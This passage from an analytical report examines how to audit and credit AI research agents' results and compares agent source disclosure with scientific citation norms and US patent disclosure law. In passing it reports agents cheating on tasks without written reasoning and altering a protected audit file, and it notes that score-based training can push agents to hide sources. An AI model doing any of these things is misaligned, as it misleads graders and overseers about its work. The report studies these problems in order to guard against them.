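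Rare successes matter because developers often run many agents and keep the best result. At 4.68% per run, 50 runs would have a 91% chance of at least one recovery. The protocol therefore counts a whole search as one attempt. If the original result was the best of 50 runs, each challenger also gets 50 runs.

Testing can become expensive. The SQLite audit cost $61.17 for 507 sessions, but Anthropic's April experiment cost about $18,000. Giving 96 challengers that budget each could cost up to $1.7 million.

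Failures also mean little if the challengers could not read their files or gave up early. The testers therefore run positive controls, in which agents get the missing information and have to use it. All 45 controls succeeded in the SQLite audit. But *DCP Harness* warns that its built-in controls only require agents to copy a marker from a file. They show that an agent can open a file and answer in the right format, which is much easier than recognising a useful idea on a web page.

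### The Yacht, Ionosphere and knapsack cases

Yacht and Ionosphere are small public datasets. In these two audits, the agent had to complete a table of how well 16 configurations of a data-analysis program perform. It started with two results, chose eight more configurations to measure and predicted the remaining six.

| | Yacht | Ionosphere |
|---|---|---|
| Two starting results only | 0.00 | 0.10 |
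| Eight measurements added, no predictions | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Original agent's completed table | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Threshold for recovery | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Best challenger | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Recoveries | 0 of 96 | 0 of 96 |

The challengers, who did not get the eight measurements, failed to reach the threshold. The second row of the table shows that the measurements alone would not have reached it either. The original agent's predictions added 0.47 points on Yacht and 0.23 on Ionosphere.

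Both results passed the first two gates, but Gate 3 was inconclusive. On Yacht, the interval for the effect of real measurements included zero, and one agent spoiled a calibration pair by changing a protected file. On Ionosphere, the lower bound of the effect was 0.09, below the required 0.30, and the calibration also missed its target. Fresh agents with real measurements probably often fell short of the threshold too, which suggests that the original runs were better than typical ones. The audits support the claim that agents without measurements rarely reach these scores, but do not establish that agents with measurements usually do.

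Neither audit used the web, so neither measures what web sources contributed.

In the knapsack case, a challenger did recover the result. The task was to choose the most valuable set of items without exceeding several limits, such as weight and volume. The original agent scored 0.9349 against a baseline of 0.9140. One challenger attempt produced two valid solutions that beat the original, scoring 0.9363 and 0.9356. The original solution was still useful, but an agent could do as well without the experiments that led to it. This was a development run, so it shows how the rule works but can't be used to estimate how often challengers would succeed.

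The result on a third dataset, Dry Bean, depended on a decision by the researchers. One challenger created an extra file in a reserved folder, which made the audit inconclusive under the original rules. After scoring the challengers, the researchers decided to treat extra files as ordinary errors, which changed the result to a pass. They label the result exploratory because they changed the rule after scoring. They also corrected an error in their checking program, which changed the SQLite verdict at Gate 3 from inconclusive to a pass. Both changes may be reasonable, and the researchers report them openly, but it would be better for an outside auditor to make them.

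The researchers ran all of these audits themselves and issued no formal certificate for any of them. A certificate would require an independent party to verify where the records came from and countersign them. Anyone can recompute the verdicts with *DCP Audit*, a free program that checks whether the files are intact and whether the verdict follows from them. It cannot check who ran the experiments, so invented records could pass if they were consistent.

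### Recoverability and priority

Ning and colleagues do not assess whether a result is historically new, and its recoverability is a poor guide to that. A theorem that nobody had proved before fails Gate 2 if 20 of 96 challengers prove it. A result that no challenger recovers may still have been in print since 1981, in a paper that the first agent never opened and the model never learned.

Assessing priority requires comparing an agent's work with earlier human work. Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) did this for ten Kaggle contests in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*. They distinguished solutions that were new relative to the agent's own earlier attempts from those that were new relative to what people had tried. To assess the second kind of novelty, they searched between 877 and 3,747 public notebooks per contest for the closest matches and had GPT-5 judge the differences. The agents' solutions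 differed more from the public notebooks than medal-winning solutions did, but performed worse.

The challengers run on the same model as the first agent, so they also have whatever it memorized in training. This helps when the first agent recalled its answer from training, because some challengers will probably recall it too, and the result will fail Gate 2 even though the log shows no lookup. But the testers will not know whether a successful challenger recalled the answer, worked it out or found it in the pages. The test also would not settle the Copenhagen group's complaint about the enzyme system, because the challengers would have had the same training as the agents that found the system.

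### Withholding the sources

To find out what the pages contributed, testers need another group of challengers that does not get them. Ning and colleagues say that a claim about the contribution of web access requires this test, but their audits don't include it. In their earlier SQLite audit, which had no web access, the best challenger scored 0.7947, compared with 0.6734 in the audit with documentation. The original agent also scored higher in the earlier audit, at 0.9433, so the two tasks were probably not equally hard, and the comparison is weak evidence of what the documentation contributed.

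Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, compared agents with and without supplied information. They used a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and gave agents the program behind one record with the task of reaching the next. Some agents got no hint. Others got an outline of the code, a description in words, a short paper about the improvement, or a combination. The score is the fraction of the speedup that the agent recovered:

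(old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record).

If the old record was 200 seconds, the new one 180 and the agent's time 190, the agent recovered half of the improvement. The difference in this score between agents with and without the short paper measures what the paper contributed.

The agents, which were models from 2025, struggled even with detailed hints. A stronger model might get much more from the same paper, so a source's measured contribution depends on the model that reads it. A developer who upgrades the model would have to measure the contribution again.

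### Splitting the credit

In an invented example, the baseline scores 0.20, the best challenger with the disclosed sources reaches 0.60, and the original agent finishes at 0.75. The sources account for 0.40 of the 0.55 total gain (73%), and the agent's own work accounts for the remaining 0.15 (27%). A grader could use 73% as the discount, but a discount that large can make hiding sources more attractive than disclosing them.

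The 0.60 depends on how many challengers there were, since the best of 96 attempts is usually better than the best of ten. In the SQLite audit, the same calculation would give the starting information 76% of the credit (0.6734 out of 0.8855). But picking four query types at random finds exactly three of the busy ones 2.6% of the time, so two or three of 96 challengers should do so by luck. That is probably how the best challenger got its score. The challengers' average score is a better basis for dividing credit, though the best score is more useful for finding out whether any recovery is possible.

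The split also depends on which contribution the grader counts first. Suppose another group of agents gets no sources but can run its own experiments, and scores 0.45. If the grader counts the agent's own work first, it credits 0.25 to that work and the remaining 0.30 to the sources.

| Counted first | Credit to sources | Credit to the agent's own work |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | 0.40 (73%) | 0.15 (27%) |
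| Own work | 0.30 (55%) | 0.25 (45%) |
| Average of both orders | 0.35 (64%) | 0.20 (36%) |

The order in which the grader counts the contributions matters because they overlap. Alone, the sources add 0.40 and the agent's work adds 0.25, which sums to 0.65, but together they add only 0.55. Either could have supplied the extra 0.10, so the grader credits it to whichever is counted first. If the experiments had been useless without the sources, the group without sources would have stayed at 0.20, and counting the agent's work first would have given the sources the whole 0.55.

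The average over all orders is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) applies it to the documents behind an AI-written summary. The shares add up to the total, and documents that contribute equally get equal shares. Measuring the Shapley value exactly requires testing every combination of contributions. Six used sources and the agent's own work make 128 combinations, which would take 12,288 attempts with 96 challengers for each combination. Sampling the combinations would require fewer attempts but make the shares less precise.

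Averaging over orders removes an arbitrary choice but ignores who published first. Suppose Okafor and Lindqvist's paper and a later blog post explain the same technique, which is worth 0.40. Either page would be enough, so each gets 0.20, even if the blogger copied the paper. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* treats low shares for duplicates as a benefit because they encourage people to write something new. But Okafor and Lindqvist also lose credit whenever someone repeats their idea and the agent retrieves the copy, whereas the usual rules of priority would let them keep all of it.

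## Disclosure rules in science and patent law

Okafor and Lindqvist would keep all of their credit under the rules of priority, because scientists can keep little besides credit for a discovery. Once a result is in print, anyone may use it without asking or paying. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957) that a scientist's property in a discovery therefore consists of recognition for making it. He thought this explained why even modest scientists fight over who was first.

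Citing someone is the ordinary way to give that recognition. A citation also shows readers where to check a claim and helps them see how much of a paper is new.

Scientific authors must cite the sources their work depends on, but they decide for themselves which ones those are. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, advises authors to cite original research directly where they can and does not accept AI-generated text as a primary source, but it does not ask them to list everything they read. A physicist who reads 300 papers over two years and cites 40 has broken no rule, provided the 40 include those the work depends on.

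### Plagiarism under US federal rules

Leaving out a source can be research misconduct. HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) revised the US rules for research that the Public Health Service funds. The revised definition of plagiarism, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Plagiarism* (2024), covers taking another person's "ideas, processes, results, or words" without appropriate credit. The earlier version, quoted in Ropes & Gray's *ORI Issues Final Changes to Research Misconduct Regulations* (2024), had the same core definition. The new text adds that near-verbatim copying counts if it materially misleads readers about the author's contribution. It excludes authorship and credit disputes, as well as stock phrases that describe a common method. Institutions have had to follow the revised rule since 1 January 2026, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Final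 Rule on Research Misconduct Regulations*.

The definition of plagiarism covers ideas and results, so rewording a source does not avoid it. In the twelve documents that Gupta and Pruthi's experts objected to, the models had reworded everything. A scientist who did the same on purpose would be committing plagiarism.

A finding of misconduct requires that someone acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, as Bloomberg Law's *HHS Federal Rule Change Clarifies Research Misconduct Proceedings* explains, and the rule defines recklessness as indifference to a known risk. There is no settled way to apply that test to an agent, but it does apply to the people who publish an agent's work. Google DeepMind's team wrote about the risk of "subconscious plagiarism" and had experts search for earlier solutions, which is hard to call indifference. A laboratory that knew of the risk and published hundreds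 of proofs without a search would be in a weaker position. The definition does not mention AI, so it is uncertain how an institution would treat such a case.

### Systematic reviews

A systematic review, unlike most papers, requires its authors to account for what they read and rejected. It gathers all the studies on a question, such as whether a drug lowers blood pressure, and its conclusion depends on the quality of the search. Readers could not tell from the reference list if the authors had skipped unfavourable studies.

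Under PRISMA 2020, the usual reporting standard for systematic reviews, authors should give the full search strategy for every database and the number of records they found, screened and kept, usually in a flow diagram. They should also name any studies they excluded that had looked eligible, and explain why. Under PRISMA-S, a 2021 extension for searches, authors should copy in each query exactly as they ran it and give the date of the search.

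The invented run would fit this format easily. The agent ran a dozen searches, got 120 results, opened 40 pages and took ideas from two. The page reporting that a third technique had failed would appear among the exclusions, along with the reason for excluding it.

This is the closest human equivalent to a log, but the authors write it themselves. If they leave out a search because they dislike the results, readers can't tell from the paper. Readers can repeat the reported searches, but databases change, so the new counts rarely match exactly. An agent's log avoids both problems if it stores every call and the text returned.

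Reviewers accept the work of documenting their searches because the completeness of the search is part of the finding. It is also part of an agent's claim that nobody has solved a problem before, but documenting the search behind a bug fix would mostly waste the reader's time.

### How reliable human citations are

Ordinary citations are less reliable than they look. In 2015 Hannah Jergas and Christopher Baethge combined 28 studies that had compared statements in medical articles with the sources cited for them. About 25% of the statements misreported the source in some way, and about 12% contained a major error, such as citing an article that did not support the claim. In their 2025 update, which covered 46 studies and about 32,000 quotations, the figures were about 17% and 8%.

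The agents that Onweller and colleagues tested did worse. For the five models shown earlier, the cited page supported the claim between 39% and 77% of the time. The comparison is rough because that test was strict and the medical studies relied on human judgement. Still, a grader who expects perfect citations from agents is holding them to a higher standard than people meet in medical journals.

Some authors also cite papers they have not opened. In *Read before you cite!* (2003), Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury estimated how many from misprints in references. A famous physics paper had about 4,300 citations, of which 196 contained a misprint. There were only 45 distinct misprints, and the most common appeared 78 times. Two people are unlikely to mistype a page number in the same way, so the repeats were probably copied from other reference lists. Dividing 45 by 196 gives 23%, their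 estimate of the share of citing authors who had consulted the original.

The estimate assumes, perhaps wrongly, that anyone who copied a misprint had not read the paper and that anyone who made a new one had. An author can read a paper carefully and then copy the reference from a colleague's list to save typing, which would make the true share of readers higher than 23%. But the experiment shows that many references came from other reference lists.

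Language models have cited papers that do not exist. In January 2026, GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported that it had scanned more than 4,800 papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and found at least 100 invented references in about 50 of them, or about 1%. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such cases, but anyone can check whether a cited paper exists.

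Invented references are the easiest of these errors to catch with a log, because no tool call can have returned the paper. A log would also show whether an agent cited a real paper without opening it. It is harder to catch an agent misreporting a paper it did open, because someone has to read both the paper and the agent's account of it.

### What venues require of AI-written papers

Conferences and preprint servers have mostly made rules about who or what did the writing. Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for research by AI systems, required each paper to list an AI system as first author and include a checklist of how much AI and people had each contributed to the hypothesis, experiments, analysis and text. For its 2026 conference, ICLR required authors to disclose any use of language models and held them responsible for false statements the models produced. In 2025, NeurIPS asked authors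 to describe their use of a language model only if it was an important or unusual part of the method, and exempted editing. The preprint server arXiv has told authors since 2023 to report significant use of text-generating AI and not to list such tools as authors.

These rules concern AI as a contributor and do little to reveal its sources. An author could comply with all of them by stating that an agent wrote the literature review, without saying which pages the agent opened. Anthropic's August experiment went a little further by requiring five references per method. The venues hold named people responsible, and those people can lose a publication or their reputation.

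### The duty to disclose in US patent law

Patent applicants have faced a stricter rule for decades. A patent examiner decides whether an invention is new and not obvious in light of the prior art, which means earlier patents, publications and other public knowledge. Applicants in the United States must disclose prior art they know of if it could count against them, usually in an information disclosure statement, a list of references filed with the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO). They have no duty to search for prior art (Lemley and Sampat, 2009, *Examiner Characteristics and the Patent Grant Rate*). The examiner conducts a separate search.

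The regulation *Duty to disclose information material to patentability* (eCFR) places this duty on each inventor, each lawyer or patent agent who prepares or handles the application, and anyone else who is substantively involved in it and associated with the inventor or owner.

The duty covers what these people know, however they learned it. *Sources of Information under 37 CFR 1.56* (USPTO, 2022), a section of the office's manual for examiners, states this explicitly. An inventor who read a damaging paper ten years ago and still remembers it has to disclose it. A rule for agents that covered only retrieved sources would miss the equivalent knowledge in the model's memory and in papers supplied in its instructions. The patent rule is broader than that, but much harder to enforce because nobody keeps a log of what inventors read.

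It also doesn't matter whether the inventor used the source. Suppose the company in the invented run applies for a patent on its end-of-training procedure. It would have to disclose Okafor and Lindqvist's paper and the blog post, because together they might make the combination obvious, but it could leave out most of the other 38 pages. If, while the application is pending, an engineer finds an older page describing the same combination, the company must disclose that page too, even though it influenced nobody. An examiner has to decide whether the invention is new to the world, and how the agent arrived at it doesn't affect that decision.

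The duty is harder to apply if the older page was among the 40 that the agent opened but no person read the log. The duty binds individuals, and they may honestly not know about the page. The manual quotes a 2001 court ruling that people who have notice of apparently material information cannot ignore it to avoid the duty. It is unclear whether an unread log would count as notice. If it doesn't, a company would have a reason not to read its agents' logs.

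### What counts as material, and the penalty

Applicants only have to disclose material information. Under the regulation, a reference is material if it adds something to what the examiner already has and either contradicts an argument the applicant makes or establishes, alone or with other references, a prima facie case against the patent. A prima facie case is one made before considering any evidence the applicant might offer in reply.

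Courts use a stricter test. In *Therasense v. Becton, Dickinson* (2011), the federal appeals court for patents held that an omitted reference is material only if the patent office would have refused the claim had it known about the reference. The court also required proof that the applicant specifically intended to deceive the office.

The two tests can produce different results. If the blog post seems to describe the company's procedure, but the company could prove the resemblance is superficial, the post might be material under the regulation, which disregards the company's reply. It would not be material in court, because the examiner would have allowed the claim after hearing the reply. USPTO's *Revision of the Duty To Disclose Information in Patent Applications* (2016) proposed changing the regulation, but the text in force in June 2026 was last amended in 2012.

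A modified *Therasense* test would suit graders. Under this test, an agent's omission is serious if seeing the source would have changed the grader's score. Unlike recall, the test would distinguish omitting a page containing the answer from omitting a software manual.

An applicant who breaks the duty can lose more than the claim that the missing reference concerned. Each numbered claim in a patent defines something the owner can stop others from doing. The heading in the office's manual, USPTO's *Duty of Disclosure* (2022), states that a violation "Affects All Claims". National Law Review's *New USPTO IDS Fees Raise Strategic Stakes for Biotech Filings* (2025) explains that a court finding of inequitable conduct, the legal term for this kind of deception, makes the whole patent worthless to its owner.

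A calculation shows why the penalty has to reach that far. Suppose a patent has 20 equally valuable claims and the applicant knows of a paper that would defeat one of them. If the applicant discloses the paper, the patent keeps 19/20 of its value. If the applicant conceals it, a court later finds that the concealment was intentional with probability p.

| Penalty for concealment | Average value if concealed | Disclosure pays when |
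|---|---|---|
| Loss of the one claim | 1 − p/20 | Never, unless p = 1 (then equal) |
| Loss of all 20 claims | 1 − p | p is above 5% |

With the narrow penalty, an applicant who hides the paper can lose only what they would have lost by disclosing it. The broad penalty makes disclosure worthwhile even when detection is rare. It plays the same role as the penalty F in the model of disclosed lookups, with the same drawback that a wrongly accused applicant could also lose everything. Requiring proof of intent protects such applicants but also lowers p.

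### Why applicants disclose too much

Patent applicants face a severe penalty for leaving out a reference, and even an accusation of inequitable conduct can do them far more harm than the small burden of listing one more. They have responded by listing more references. JD Supra's *USPTO Institutes Additional Fees for Large Information Disclosure Statement Filings* observes that terms such as "material" are partly subjective, so applicants have an incentive to disclose all the art they know.

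Deciding which references to leave out also costs money. National Law Review reports that biotechnology patent applications often grow out of grant proposals and draft papers with long reference lists. To submit only the material references, a lawyer would have to evaluate each one, so many lawyers submit them all.

USPTO's *Setting and Adjusting Patent Fees During Fiscal Year 2025* (2024) reports that about 77% of applications contain fewer than 25 items from the applicant. The trouble comes from long lists, some of which have thousands or even tens of thousands of items, many of them irrelevant or repetitive. The office gives examiners about 80,000 extra hours a year to read large submissions, at a cost of $10 million.

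In 2006 the patent office proposed that applicants who listed more than 20 references explain their relevance, which would have been close to full source disclosure. The office did not adopt the proposal and gave examiners more time instead.

Since 19 January 2025, applicants have paid a fee based on the total number of items they list during an application.

| Items listed | Share of applications | Total fee |
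|---|---|---|
| 50 or fewer | 87% | None |
| 51 to 100 | 5% | $200 |
| 101 to 200 | 4% | $500 |
| More than 200 | 4% | $800 |

Applicants pay in steps. Someone who files 51 items pays $200, then $300 when filing 50 more, and another $300 when filing 100 more after that. An item listed twice normally counts twice. The applicant must also state in writing which fee is due, if any. If the statement or the fee is missing, the office puts the list in the file, but the examiner does not consider it.

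The fee is poorly suited to the longest lists because it stays at $800 however far a list runs past 201 items. A list of 201 items costs about $4 per item, while a list of 1,000 costs 80 cents per item. The $800 is also trivial compared with the risk of losing a patent. The office did not expect the fee to have a large effect on applicants, though it hoped that some would filter out irrelevant items.

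The patent lawyer Carl Oppedahl objects to charging at all. In *IDSs just got more expensive*, he argues that an applicant agonising over whether to disclose a reference should simply disclose it, and calls the new fee a penalty. His objection is fair for an applicant with 50 good references and a doubtful 51st, who now pays $200 for being candid, with no discount for a small firm. But the office's time also costs money, and before 2025 applicants with short lists were helping to pay for it.

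Deducting points for each cited page would be a mistake, because an agent that had used 60 pages could raise its score by omitting ten of them. A better rule would deduct nothing for accurate entries and penalize padding, which a grader can check for by asking the agent to state briefly what each source contributed.

AI could make the lists of references in patent filings even longer. USPTO (2024) issued guidance on using AI tools in patent work, and IPWatchdog's *Tips for Using AI Tools After the USPTO’s Recent Guidance for Practitioners* (2024) quotes its warning that unchecked tools could burden the office with irrelevant submissions. The guidance requires a person to review every reference on the list before filing it, according to National Law Review's *Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools in Practice*. This review becomes the slowest step, because an agent can find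 a thousand references in an afternoon, more than a lawyer can read in that time.

### Whether examiners use the lists

Disclosure by patent applicants may be of limited value, because examiners make little use of it when they reject claims. In *Do Applicant Patent Citations Matter?*, Cotropia, Lemley and Sampat (2010) examined the files of more than a thousand cases and concluded that examiners had found most of the references they used in rejections themselves. Applicants supplied over three-quarters of the references on file but only 12.7% of those that examiners used in rejections (271 Patent Blog, *Study*, 2010).

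Nexus Decode's *Do US patent examiners consider applicant-submitted prior art?* (2014) gives the published version's rates for each kind of reference. These rates show that the items applicants listed rarely had any effect.

| Reference from the applicant | Used in a rejection |
|---|---|
| US patent | About 2% |
| Foreign patent | 2.9% |
| Other publications | 1.1% |

The last row is the most discouraging for a disclosure rule. Lemley and Sampat had found that examiners contributed 43.6% of the citations to earlier patents but only 9.5% of the citations to other publications, such as scientific papers. Examiners search patents well but papers badly, so applicants' lists should help them most with papers, yet those were the entries they used least.

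The 2010 draft of *Do applicant patent citations matter?* (Cotropia, Lemley and Sampat, 2013) concluded that examiners "effectively ignore" nearly everything applicants submit. The published version says only that examiners "rarely use" it in rejections. The milder wording is fairer. An examiner may read a reference carefully and correctly conclude that it doesn't defeat any claim. Examiners also tend to add references that they intend to use, which makes their own references look more useful in the count. The study covered only granted patents, so it would exclude any application that failed because of a reference the applicant submitted.

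Cotropia and colleagues considered several innocent explanations for why examiners seldom used the references that applicants submitted. Applicants might have written their claims to avoid those references, but examiners also seldom used references submitted after the claims were written. The references might have been weak, but examiners also seemed less likely to use those that foreign patent offices had found for the same invention, which should be better than average. The remaining explanations were that examiners lacked time or preferred references they had found themselves, and the team favoured the second. Nexus Decode correctly replies that the data do not test this explanation. Robert Budens, the head of the examiners' union, objected in Managing IP's *Examiners' union criticises Lemley study* that the team should have asked whether the prior art that examiners applied was at least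 as good as the applicants'.

Lack of time might largely explain why patent examiners neglect the references applicants submit. Lemley estimated in 2001 that an examiner spends about 18 hours on an application over three or four years, including reading it, searching, writing the rejection and answering the applicant. Spending one minute on each of 1,000 references would take almost 17 hours. Lemley and Sampat report that the patent office also judged examiners largely by points for first decisions and closed cases, and gave no points for searching. Under these conditions, an examiner has little reason to study a long list from the person who wants the patent.

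### A list of a thousand references

In the application for US patent 11,925,202, which was later disputed, the applicant submitted more than 1,000 references. USPTO's *Ecto World, LLC v. RAI Strategic Holdings, Inc* (2025) puts this at over 40 times the typical number. The examiner asked the applicant to point out any that deserved particular attention, but the file contains no reply. The examiner then signed a note that all the references had been considered, and the office granted the patent.

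Two companies later challenged the patent through inter partes review, in which the office reconsiders a patent it has granted. They relied entirely on references from the list. The office's appeal board refused to hear the case because the examiner had already seen those references.

Listing a reference can therefore protect the patent as well as satisfy the duty to disclose. In *An IDS is Now the Best Defense Against IPRs*, Crouch (2025) interprets the decision that followed as strengthening this protection. Coke Morgan Stewart, the patent office's acting director, ruled that challengers must explain how the examiner went wrong even if the examiner never applied the reference. But she cancelled the board's refusal and told it to consider the length of the list and the applicant's silence, an exception Crouch describes as narrow.

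According to National Law Review, the board then agreed that the office had erred and attributed the error partly to the applicant's failure to answer. The challengers still did not get their review, because a parallel case before a US trade agency was well advanced.

An agent could get the same advantage from a long list of sources. If it cites 40 pages and a grader later finds the answer on the 31st, its developer can truthfully reply that the agent disclosed the page. A disclosure rule should therefore not protect an agent that merely lists a page. An agent that took the answer from a page should have to say so, and to respond when a grader asks which pages mattered, though its response may be wrong.

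### How far these rules carry over to agents

Scientists disclose their sources largely because their reputations depend on it. A biologist found to have plagiarized may lose jobs and grants for years, and colleagues who notice a missing citation can complain to someone who cares. An agent begins its next session with no such history and gains nothing from the peer recognition Merton described. It therefore lacks one human motive for hiding sources, but training on scores can give it another. The developer does have a reputation to protect, as OpenAI's corrections in August suggest, so it makes sense to publish disclosure failures under the developer's name.

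A disclosure rule for research agents also has to make people or companies liable. Otherwise a laboratory could blame the agent for an omission, and the evaluator would have nobody to hold to account. Patent law names the individuals who owe the duty to disclose, and the patent office likewise holds a practitioner responsible for a list that software produced. For research agents, the consequence of an omission could be the loss of a published benchmark score, or the correction or retraction of a paper.

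Copying the requirement of intent would be unwise. Courts infer a person's intent from emails, testimony and motives. The nearest equivalent for an agent is its written reasoning, but AISI found that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote none in most of its cheating cases. A grader also doesn't need to establish intent, because a score is just as misleading if the agent omitted a page through a summarising error. It is simpler to correct the score for every material omission, whatever the cause, and reserve heavier penalties for omissions that the log shows to be frequent or selective.

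Patent lawyers and AI research agents differ most in how much work a long source list takes. Lawyers charge for their time and still submit thousands of references, while an agent can export its whole log with almost no effort. Without a requirement to separate the sources an agent used from those it only retrieved, the problem that affects 13% of patent applications would affect nearly every research run.

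A language model can now read 1,000 references without using up an examiner's 18 hours, and CAISI's reviewing models already do something similar with transcripts. This weakens the comparison with the patent study because an automated grader has no backlog, though a person still has to check what it flags.

A grader can check an AI agent's log to see whether it opened a paper. Patent examiners have never had such a record of what an inventor read, and a challenger trying to prove that an inventor knew of a paper may need years of litigation and some luck in finding evidence in someone's correspondence.
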